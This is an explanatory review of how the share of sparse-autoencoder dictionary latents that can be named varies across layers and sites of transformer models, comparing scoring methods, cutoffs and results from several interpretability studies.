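# How the share of dictionary latents that people can name varies across the layers and sites of a neural network

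## What is a dictionary latent, and when does it count as nameable?

A large language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next word. Researchers call the numbers inside the network its activations. They encode what the model has computed about the text so far, but nobody chose what each number should stand for, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. They started with single neurons, but most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of text with nothing visible in common.

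A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from this hypothesis. Under superposition, each concept has a direction in the space of activations, and the directions can crowd together because only a few concepts are present at any moment. The units worth interpreting would then be these directions. Dictionary learning searches for a large collection of directions such that any activation the network produces is roughly the sum of a handful of them, each scaled by some amount. A dictionary latent is one unit of this collection, with a fixed direction and, on each token of text, an activation that is usually zero.

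The last step is to describe the latent in words. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent whose description was "legal terms and court case references". Some descriptions predict very well when a latent will fire and others hardly predict it at all, so only some of the latents in any dictionary are nameable. That share depends on where in the network the dictionary sits, how researchers trained it, and what they accept as a name.

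### The three sites in a layer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. First, the attention block adds information from earlier positions. It has several attention heads that work in parallel, and a linear map, $W_O$, combines their outputs into one vector. Then the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately and adds its output.

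Researchers can train a dictionary on the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes dictionaries for all three sites at every layer of the 26-layer and 42-layer versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. An MLP-output dictionary covers what one block contributes, while a residual-stream dictionary at the same layer also covers everything earlier blocks added.

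In Gemma Scope, "attention output" means the concatenated outputs of the heads before $W_O$ is applied. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses activations from the same point. Readers might expect the term to mean the vector after $W_O$, which is added to the residual stream, but dictionaries for the two vectors need not have the same latents.

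### The dictionary and its training

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild its own input. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into latent activations $f(x)$, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

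If $x$ has $n$ entries, $f(x)$ has many more, often tens or hundreds of thousands. Entry $i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The function $\sigma$ keeps most entries at zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, removes negative values; JumpReLU removes everything below a positive threshold that each latent learns for itself; TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

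$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises a decomposition that is not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. (TopK needs no second part because it fixes the number of active latents.) In early SAEs, $S$ was the sum of the latent activations, which pushes activations below their correct values. For example, if a latent should have the value 1 and $\lambda = 1$, an activation of $f$ gives a loss of $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, half the correct value. Gemma Scope's SAEs avoid this by penalising the number of active latents instead.

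Whatever $\hat{x}$ misses is the reconstruction error, and no latent corresponds to it. Many papers call the units "features", but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself may use. A transcoder has a similar structure but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe the MLP's computation and not only the result.

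L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) set out to describe the latents in Gemma 2 9B dictionaries of 131,000 latents. L0 in these dictionaries ranges from 30 to 66 depending on the layer, so on average fewer than one latent in a thousand is active on a token.

Latents that never or almost never fire are called dead. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set the threshold at one token in ten million. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the text used to test it. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in snippets of 256 tokens, an average of 15% of the latents in a layer did not fire. With snippets of 1,024 tokens, the figure was 5%. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the dictionaries'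 training data, it was 1%, even with the short snippets. In a dictionary of this size, the difference between 15% and 1% is about 18,000 latents, which a researcher would exclude or keep depending on the choice of text.

### From activations to a description

A dictionary of 131,000 latents for each of 42 layers comes to about 5.5 million latents, far too many for people to read. The usual procedure therefore hands the work to a second language model. The version that Paulo and colleagues built goes like this:

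1. Run the model under study over a large sample of text and record where each latent fires and how strongly.
2. For each latent, pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which it fires, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed.
3. Show these to a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) and ask for one short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model as scorer, together with snippets on which the latent does and does not fire, and measure how well the scorer can tell which is which. In their main comparisons this took 100 snippets of each kind.

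Step 3 yields a description for every latent, whatever the latent does, so only a description's score gives a reason to call it a name. Cunningham and colleagues scored each description by the correlation between predicted and true activations. Among the first five latents in one of the dictionaries from 2023, the description of a latent for the letter W scored 0.55, the legal one scored only 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction.

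The score measures the description, however, and only indirectly the latent. For one Gemma latent, Paulo and colleagues showed the describing model only the examples that activated the latent most strongly, and got a description about buffers and barriers. It scored 0.80 on fuzzing, one of their tests, which the next part defines. Examples from the whole range of activations gave a broader description that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.95. For another latent, the strongest examples gave the better result, a clear description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the full range gave a muddled one about prepositions that scored 0.57. So a low score can mean that the latent has no simple meaning, or that the describing model was given the wrong examples.

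Whether step 4 uses new text also matters. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had their scorer predict activations on the same sequences used to write the description, which is easier than predicting them on new sequences.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three scores account for most of the published numbers. The oldest is simulation. The scorer reads the description and predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}$:

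$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a description that carries no information scores 0. Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token.

Detection asks for less. The scorer sees whole snippets and decides for each one whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing the snippets come with some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks sit where the description would put them. For both, a natural measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of snippet:

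$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{correct item}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{incorrect item}]\big)$$

Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and with equal numbers of each kind the score is the same as plain accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scorer ranks the items, so detection scores of 0.7 in two papers may not be comparable.

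The three scores can differ sharply for the same latent. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B that fires on certain linking verbs, as in "this is needed because". Its description scores 0.90 on fuzzing, where the verb is marked for the scorer, but 0.43 on detection, because the description is too vague about which sentences qualify. Another latent, for web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer can easily identify such an address but cannot predict which parts of it activate the latent. Both latents would count as nameable under a fuzzing test, but each would fail at least one of the other tests. All three scores concern the text that activates a latent. A separate intervention score measures how well a description fits the change in the model's output when someone increases the latent's activation.

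### How well the scores agree with people

Automated scores are meant to stand in for human judgment, which researchers commonly collect through blind ratings. In the Gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed raters texts that activate a latent, without revealing which dictionary it came from. They asked whether some explanation fits the latent's behaviour, especially on the strongest examples. Raters answered Yes, Maybe or No, scored as 2, 1 and 0. The share of nameable latents can be calculated directly from such ratings, given a rule for counting the Maybes.

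The drawback is that people rate few latents. *Jumping Ahead* reports 405 ratings from five raters, spread over three layers, three sites and several kinds of SAE, which is 45 for each combination of layer and site. If roughly half the latents in a combination are nameable, sampling error alone can move the estimate by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

To check the automated scores, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale against a total of 700 texts. They compared the human and automated rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 descriptions, a lead of 0.09 is weak evidence that fuzzing is the best of the three. All three methods agree loosely with human ratings, so they can separate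 good descriptions from bad ones across a large set, but they will misplace a fair number of latents near any cutoff.

Newer scorer models may do better. In *C²R* (2026), which introduces a method for training SAEs, three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's scoring work on 30 latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their predictions matched the model's in 97.3% of cases, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74.

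Confidence in fuzzing has fallen somewhat since 2025. Van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly scored the same latents in two models, changing one thing at a time. When they reworded a description but kept its meaning, stable differences between latents accounted for 82% of the variance in detection scores in one model and 93% in the other, compared with 24% and 27% for fuzzing. When they drew new example texts, stable differences accounted for no more than 35% of the variance in any score. These results are hard to reconcile with the human comparison, because a score that changes so much on repetition should not track human ratings well. The two studies used different models and computed fuzzing differently, which may explain the conflict.

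Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different weakness, which is that counting marked tokens can separate right items from wrong ones. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, stores fuzzing results for a dictionary on the small model GPT-2. In these tests the wrong items had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the right ones 1.9. A rule that is given the number of marks on the wrong items, and only counts marks, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the description. The language models that read the description averaged 0.838. They may not have used the cue, since removing it did not change the level of the one scorer that Chen retested. The study also does not show that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong. The objection concerns the level of scores, so it affects shares, which depend on a cutoff, more than comparisons.

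### The nameable share

With a test and a cutoff in hand, the definition is short. Take layer $\ell$ and site $s$, and let $A_{\ell,s}$ be the set of live latents there. Let $T(i)$ be the score of latent $i$'s description under test $T$, and let $c$ be the cutoff. The nameable share is

$$N_{\ell,s}(T, c) = \frac{\#\{\, i \in A_{\ell,s} : T(i) \ge c \,\}}{\#A_{\ell,s}}$$

Every term in the definition of the nameable share is a choice, and the cutoff has the most visible effect. For the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of 0.76, with a quarter of latents below 0.67 and a quarter above 0.86 (random descriptions have a median of 0.51). They don't set a cutoff, but from the quartiles, a cutoff of 0.67 would make about 75% of the latents nameable, 0.76 would make 50%, and 0.86 would make 25%, all for the same model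 and dictionaries. Within this range, raising the cutoff by 0.01 lowers the share by two or three percentage points.

The same thing happens with a test that uses no descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people five snippets, four of which activate a latent, and asked them to find the one that doesn't. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Over 56 latents from the MLP outputs of a small model, SmolLM2, people averaged 65%. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with Claude Sonnet 3.5's, well above any correlation in the earlier comparison. People scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven.

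| Dictionary and test | Cutoff | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, fuzzing (Paulo and colleagues) | 0.67 | about 75% |
| same | 0.76 | about 50% |
| same | 0.86 | about 25% |
| SmolLM2, MLP output, people find the intruder (Paulo and Belrose) | 30% | about 86% |
| same | 80% | about 33% |

The intruder test is looser than naming in one respect, because a latent that nobody can describe could still pass it. Paulo and Belrose doubt that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that can be put briefly into words. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which texts belong to it.

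A few studies state a cutoff and defend it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns a model of protein structure, requires an intruder accuracy of at least 0.5. Guessing would reach that level at most once in a thousand times, even for the latent with the fewest trials. The study's code also records a weaker criterion, that a latent beat chance at the 5% significance level, and 61 of the 141 latents (43%) meet it. Either rule is defensible, but readers learn little from "43% of latents are interpretable" unless they know which rule was used.

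Most of the literature reports average scores rather than the share of latents that are nameable, and the share can't be calculated from the average without the full distribution of scores. If every latent in one layer scores 0.75, and in another layer half score 0.95 and half score 0.55, both layers average 0.75. But at a cutoff of 0.80, the nameable share is zero in the first layer and 50% in the second. Scoring noise can also change the share without changing the average, because it spreads the scores out, which tends to push extra latents over a high cutoff and drop others below a low one. The nameable share can therefore change with depth even when the average score stays flat.

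## Does the nameable share rise or fall with depth?

The published results disagree. Latents in late layers are harder to name than those in early layers in some studies, but easier or about the same in others. The middle layers score best in one study and worst in another. Few of these studies measured the share of latents that people can name. Most plotted an average or median score, one plotted a maximum, and one plotted a lead over rival methods. These different measures explain some of the disagreement, and what remains is mostly about the first few layers and the last few.

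### Falling scores in the first studies

The idea that later layers are harder to explain comes from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and scored the descriptions by simulation. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, just over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, so about 0.3% were nameable at this strict cutoff.

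Scores fell steeply when Bills and colleagues moved to larger models, and OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. But larger models also have wider layers, so a fall in scores with model size cannot show that depth is the cause.

Low scores for neurons also need not mean low scores for latents in the same layer. The Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the study, gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions that a description could predict well, and the directions they found averaged 0.718. The search selected for high scores, so 0.718 is not typical of directions in the layer. Still, the layer contained directions that GPT-4 could describe well, and most of the layer's neurons did not line up with them.

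Cunningham and colleagues tested dictionary latents in the same year, on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. Each dictionary had 1,024 latents, twice the number of entries in the residual stream. At each layer they averaged the simulation scores of 150 latents and compared the average with four alternatives: the individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. Their lead shrank with depth, and they scored about the same as ICA by layer 4 and had almost no lead left in layer 5, the last layer.

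GPT-4 wrote each description from five text fragments on which the latent fired strongly, and GPT-3.5 then predicted activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones. Including strong fragments makes the test easier, so Cunningham and colleagues repeated it with only random fragments. All scores fell considerably, but the latents still beat the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers. Their lead therefore seems to shrink with depth whether or not the test includes strong fragments.

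A lead is a difference between two averages, though:

$$\Delta_\ell = \bar{r}_\ell^{\,\text{latents}} - \bar{r}_\ell^{\,\text{rival}}$$

The gap $\Delta_\ell$ can shrink because the latents get worse or because the rival method's directions get better. If ICA found more describable directions in layer 5 than in layer 1, $\Delta_\ell$ would fall even if the nameable share of the latents stayed the same. So the result mainly shows how much dictionary learning adds over the rival method at each depth.

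Cunningham and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, and the latents there may be more complex because they build on earlier ones. GPT-4 may also have missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token, which language models of the time were bad at finding. Late latents are also often best described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown. For example, one latent in layer 5 fires inside an open bracket, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of the closing parenthesis. It is easy to name from its output, but the texts that activate it include dates, acronyms and many kinds of phrases.

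The nameable share depends on which of these explanations is right. If GPT-4 missed the pattern or saw the wrong evidence, the latents are nameable and a better procedure would name them, but it would help less if the latents are more complex, since a short description may not be enough for them.

Cunningham and colleagues also skipped any latent whose activation varied within fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments, so their curve covers only fairly common latents. When they trained dictionaries on the MLPs, many latents outside the early layers never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the MLP has neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Counting dead latents as unnameable would by itself make the nameable share drop steeply after the early layers. The usual definition leaves them out, so the share in a later layer describes a much smaller part of the dictionary.

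### Level scores in Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues compared layers in much finer detail, using the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents each. They scored about 300 latents per layer on fuzzing and detection and plotted the median for each layer. Scores are lowest in the earliest layers and stay roughly constant after the first few.

A median is more useful here than a mean, because it fixes the share at one cutoff. Half the latents in a layer score at or above the median, so if every layer has the same median $m$, then every layer has the same share at the cutoff $m$:

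$$\operatorname{median}_\ell = m \;\text{ for all } \ell \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_{\ell,s}(T, m) = \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ for all } \ell$$

At a cutoff near the overall fuzzing median of 0.76, about half the latents should be nameable in every layer after the first few. The curve does not show the share at a stricter cutoff such as 0.9, because one layer could have many more excellent descriptions than another with the same median. With 300 latents per layer, sampling error could also hide a difference of up to about eight percentage points between two layers.

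Scores vary a lot within each layer. To illustrate their method, Paulo and colleagues took one sentence and picked eight latents at random from those most active on four of its words. Three came from layer 0. Two of these had loose descriptions, such as "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", which scored 0.70 on one test and 0.57 on the other. The third responds to adjectives for expertise, such as "experienced" and "skilled", and scored 0.88 and 0.83. A latent from layer 40 scored about as low as the two with loose descriptions, at 0.63 and 0.59. Eight latents are too few to show how scores change with depth, but they show that a layer with a low median can still contain latents that are easy to name.

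The curve may be flat partly because the dictionaries were trained on the residual stream. The stream carries earlier layers' output forward, so a dictionary at layer 30 partly describes what the model computed at layer 10. Cunningham and colleagues found that many latents in successive layers of Pythia-70M correspond to similar concepts and often point in similar directions. If the same is true of Gemma, the later layers would score alike partly because they contain many of the same latents. The latents that first appear at each layer could then become harder to name with depth without changing the median much.

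The curve also shows only how well a description predicts the activating text. Paulo and colleagues found that scores based on the effect on the model's output rise with depth.

### A peak in the middle layers on CE-Bench

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, found the best scores in the middle of the network. They wanted a test of interpretability that needs no language model as judge. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, and the two stories in a pair describe the subject in opposite ways. For the subject "computer", one story is about an all-powerful machine and the other about a dusty device that cannot add two numbers. The score for a dictionary then comes from the activations of its latents:

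1. For each story, average every latent's activation over all tokens. This gives two lists of numbers, $V_1$ and $V_2$.
2. Compute the contrast $C = |V_1 - V_2|$ for every latent and keep only the largest value.
3. Compute $D = |V_1 + V_2 - I_{\text{avg}}|$, where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all story pairs, and again keep only the largest value. This measures how far a latent's response to this subject differs from its usual response.
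4. Add the two values and subtract a penalty:

$$\text{score} = \max_i C_i + \max_i D_i - 0.25\,S$$

Gulko and colleagues call $S$ the sparsity. $S$ presumably measures how many latents are active, since a higher $S$ lowers the score. They applied the test to Gemma Scope's 16,000-latent residual-stream dictionaries for layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Layers 10 and 15 had the highest scores.

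Because of the two maxima, the score does not measure a share of latents. One dictionary could have a single latent that cleanly separates the two stories and 15,999 that respond to nothing in particular. In a second dictionary, half the latents could have a clear meaning, and the best of them could separate the stories equally well. If $D$ and $S$ are also the same, both dictionaries get the same score, although the nameable share is almost zero in the first and 50% in the second. The benchmark also doesn't use descriptions, so a latent could determine the score even if nobody can say what it responds to.

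Besides the maximum, Gulko and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the latents: an average and a count of those more than one standard deviation from the mean. The count is the closest of the three to a share. They compared each version with SAEBench, an established set of tests for sparse autoencoders that uses a language model to score descriptions. For every pair of dictionaries, they checked whether the two benchmarks agreed on which was better. The maximum agreed with SAEBench on 77% of pairs, the average on 71% and the count on 56%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a reasonable argument for using the maximum to compare dictionaries at one layer. It gives little support to the depth curve, because at least 46 of the 48 dictionaries in the check came from layer 12. The dictionaries in the depth comparison had no public SAEBench scores.

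CE-Bench's design probably favours the middle layers too. The two stories differ in their overall meaning, and the test averages each latent over a whole story. A latent that fires on one word in a hundred averages only a hundredth of its strength when firing, however easy it is to name. Latents that follow the topic or tone of a passage have much higher averages. If these are most common in the middle layers, CE-Bench scores would peak there whatever the nameable share is.

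Gulko and colleagues describe rescaling $C$ and $D$ to a common range before taking the maximum, but in their worked example the largest contrast for "computer" is 109.3. It is therefore unclear whether differences in raw activation size also affect the comparison between layers.

### Pass rates in 2026

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, come closer to measuring a share, because they set cutoffs and count the latents that pass. They also used the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 latents, at layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. Their largest experiment covered 250 latents, 50 from each layer. A language-model agent called DAFI writes three descriptions for each latent and revises them for up to ten rounds. One covers the text that activates the latent, another covers what the model tends to write when someone turns the latent up, and the last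 explains how the two are connected. Each description has its own test:

- **Input:** A language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and similar prompts that should not. At least 80% of each group must behave as predicted.
- **Output:** A judge picks out the tokens that fit the description. The score is the part of the latent's positive effect that these tokens cover, minus a penalty for tokens that the latent makes less likely. It must reach 0.5.
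- **Connection:** A judge rates how well the explanation links the two ends, from 1 to 5. It must reach 4.

The share of latents that pass all three tests is highest at layer 24, the deepest of the five layers. Two of the tests depend on the model's output, and latents at layer 24 act on that output almost directly because the model has only 26 layers. Layer 24 could therefore have the highest share even if the text that activates its latents is no easier to describe than the text that activates latents at other layers.

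The study also provides evidence that some variation with depth comes from the method of description. On 100 latents, Liu and colleagues compared their agent with Token Change, an older method that describes a latent in a single pass from the tokens whose probability it changes. The agent's average output score was 67%, compared with 28% for Token Change, and its scores varied less from layer to layer. Both methods were tested on the same dictionaries and layers, so the smaller variation came from the better method of description.

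The overall nameable share depends even more on the describer. Once the agent could reuse stored notes on its successful revisions, its joint pass rate on new latents rose from 58% to 92%, with no change to the model, the dictionaries or the cutoffs. A figure such as "58% of latents are nameable" therefore partly reflects the effort put into describing them, and a difference of a few points between layers could disappear with a better agent.

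The judgments are also somewhat noisy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the descriptions and judged them. When GPT-5.6-Sol judged the same evidence, it agreed on 87% of pass decisions for output and 80% for the connection. Two researchers who rated 40 latents without seeing the scores agreed with the connection decisions more often, at 95.0% and 92.5%. Judging errors matter less for the average over all layers than for comparisons between layers, because each layer has 50 latents and sampling alone gives its share a margin of up to 14 points in either direction.

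Studies of newer dictionaries have so far added little evidence about depth. Liu and colleagues also ran their agent on Qwen-Scope, a family of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, but they sampled only 20 latents from each of five layers of Qwen3-1.7B, too few to detect anything but a very steep trend. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries at every layer of Gemma 3 27B, but it tests whether existing labels still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. Its dictionaries would suit a depth study well because they all have 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20.

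### Hand labels in vision transformers

All the scores so far come from automated procedures. The best source for a large comparison by hand across all layers is a study of vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, but otherwise works much like a language model. Kim, Kim and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer of three such models: a standard image classifier; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

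In their first experiment, they drew 640 items at random from a mix of latents and neurons at each layer, and rated each as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0) without knowing which type it was. To guard against their own bias, they also had 16 students with no special knowledge of the field rate items. Both groups rated latents well above neurons at every layer. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

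The average rating puts limits on the nameable share without fixing it. If $y$ is the fraction of Yes ratings and $m$ the fraction of Maybes, the average is $r = y + m/2$. Since $y + m$ cannot exceed 1, the share of clear Yes ratings must lie in this range:

$$\max(0,\, 2r - 1) \;\le\; y \;\le\; r$$

An average of 0.8, for instance, could mean that anywhere from 60% to 80% of the latents are clearly interpretable. A middle layer could therefore have a lower average than an early one just because more of its latents are borderline.

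In the second experiment of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues labelled 200 latents by hand in each of 33 layers across three models, 6,600 in total. They sorted the latents into categories and checked one another's work. The categories include "polysemantic", for latents that respond to several unrelated things, and "uninterpretable", for latents with no visible pattern. Latents outside these two categories could fairly be counted as nameable. The study gives the proportions only in a chart, and its text does not state the share for each layer.

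The kinds of latent change with depth in a fairly regular way:

| Depth | Typical latents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | colours, lines, small shapes, positions in the image | a corner detector in layer 0 that fires only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches |
| Middle | parts of objects, spatial relations | the foreheads of various animals (layer 5); elsewhere, the space between two objects, or vanishing points |
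| Late | whole objects and specific classes | Granny Smith apples (layer 9) |

Kim and colleagues think that middle layers have lower ratings because many of their latents are abstract and hard to interpret. Their dictionaries offer some indirect support. Deeper layers generally needed more latents, or more of them active at once, to reach the same reconstruction quality, but the last two layers needed fewer. This would make sense if the representation becomes more complex with depth and then simpler just before the output.

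But the way raters saw the latents may also have made those in early and late layers easier to interpret. Researchers usually show the whole images that activate a latent most. Kim and colleagues found that this fails in early layers, where a latent may fire on a single patch and the rest of the image is distracting. Once they added the patch, early latents that had looked meaningless became consistently interpretable. They also displayed the image class that activates a latent most, which is especially informative in late layers. The middle layers had no comparable aid. Part of the dip there could therefore come from the display, although some middle-layer latents, such as those for vanishing points and gaps between objects, do seem harder to recognise.

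A high rating does not always mean that people can name the latent. Kim and colleagues found some latents hard to describe in a few words even when the images shared an obvious pattern, so their ratings are closer to the intruder test than to a test of descriptions.

### Which disagreements are real

Side by side, the studies look like this:

| Study | Model and site | Layers | Latents per layer | What the curve plots | Shape |
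|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2, MLP neurons | all | all neurons (307,200 in total) | simulation score | possibly lower in later layers |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 0 to 5 | 150 | lead in average simulation score over other methods | falls, almost gone in the last layer |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, residual stream | early to late, in a 42-layer model | about 300 | median fuzzing and detection scores | low in the first few layers, then level |
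| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 16,000, but only the maximum counts | CE-Bench score | highest at layers 10 and 15 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 50 in the largest experiment | share that passes all three tests | highest at layer 24 |
| Kim and colleagues | three vision transformers, residual stream | all (33 in total) | 640 ratings, shared with neurons; 200 labels | average human rating | high at both ends, lower in the middle |

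The two results for Gemma 2 2B can both be true, even though they come from the same family of dictionaries and put the best layer in different places. CE-Bench depends on the single most responsive latent, while Liu and colleagues count how many latents pass a set of tests that mostly concern the output. Layer 15 could easily have the strongest latent for telling stories apart while a larger share of latents pass at layer 24. Neither result contradicts the flat curve for Gemma 2 9B, which shows how well descriptions predict the activating text.

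CE-Bench and the vision study give conflicting results for the middle layers, and here too both may be right. If middle layers contain the most abstract latents, the best of them should be good at separating two stories that differ in overall meaning, but a typical one would be hard for a person to recognise. This is only a possible explanation, since no study has applied both tests to the same model.

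The disagreement about late layers is more serious. Cunningham and colleagues saw the advantage of latents almost vanish in the last layer of Pythia-70M, while Paulo and colleagues found that scores stayed level in Gemma. These results don't conflict if the advantage shrank because rival methods improved. If late latents in Pythia-70M did have worse descriptions, the difference could plausibly come from either the models or the methods. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so its last layer is a sixth of the network and also has to prepare the output. The Gemma dictionaries were over a hundred times larger and were trained with a better method. The Gemma curve is the better guide to current models, but it is not conclusive, because *Jumping Ahead* reports a low score at layer 20 of the same model, and scores also fall with depth for Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers.

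The results conflict most clearly in the earliest layers, which have the lowest scores in Gemma 2 9B but high ratings in vision transformers. In Pythia-70M, these layers are where latents had their largest lead. Part of the conflict may arise because a single layer covers more of the depth of a small model. Three layers of Gemma 2 9B cover about 7% of its depth, while one layer of Pythia-70M covers 17%, so a short dip at the start of a large model might not show up in a small one.

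The other part of the vision study's explanation, that early latents looked meaningless until people saw the exact patch, doesn't apply well to the Gemma study. The describing model's input already showed which tokens activated the latent, and in fuzzing the scorer's input had marked tokens too. Low early scores in Gemma must therefore have some other cause, such as latents that activate on loose groups of words, or dictionaries that differ between layers in ways other than depth.

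## Do the residual stream, MLP and attention outputs differ?

Most of the depth curves come from the residual stream. Latents from a single MLP or attention block could be easier or harder to name, because each block does a narrower job. In direct comparisons, the residual stream and the MLP output score almost the same. Attention output scores worst in a large automated comparison, but human raters found no difference between the sites. The kind of dictionary often affects scores more than the site does.

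### Residual stream and MLP output in Llama 3.1 8B

Paulo and colleagues compared two sites in Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries with 262,000 latents each. The table gives the median score at each site, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Site | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.86) | 0.83 (0.68 to 0.85) |
| MLP output | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.86) | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.85) |

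The residual stream scores 0.02 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection, but scores vary much more within each site, with interquartile ranges of 0.15 to 0.21. A random residual-stream latent would therefore outscore a random latent from another site only slightly more than half the time.

The residual stream's lead in the share of nameable latents depends on the fuzzing cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.79, half of the MLP latents pass, compared with about 55% of the residual-stream latents if scores are spread evenly between the quartiles. At 0.86, a quarter pass at either site.

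A difference this small could easily come from the dictionaries. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with a dictionary of 131,000 latents and 0.73 with one of 16,000. That gap is larger than the one between sites in Llama. They write that residual-stream latents also score higher than MLP latents in Gemma 2 9B, but they give no MLP scores for that model, so readers can't tell how much higher.

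### Human ratings at all three sites

Rajamanoharan and colleagues included all three sites in the human ratings of their Gated SAE study. Their main question was whether Gated SAEs are as interpretable as the older ReLU kind. (A Gated SAE decides whether a latent is active separately from how strongly, which avoids the shrunken activations of early SAEs.) They trained both kinds at each combination of site and layer:

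- **Pythia-2.8B:** Five raters each judged one latent from each dictionary, across five layers and three sites. This gives 150 latents.
- **Gemma-7B:** Seven raters covered four layers and three sites. One of them judged two latents from each dictionary and the others judged one, which gives 192 latents.

Raters saw the latents in random order and were also blinded to site and layer, with one exception. Because of a debugging problem, they judged the Gemma-7B attention latents separately and so knew their site. This affects 64 of the study's 114 attention latents.

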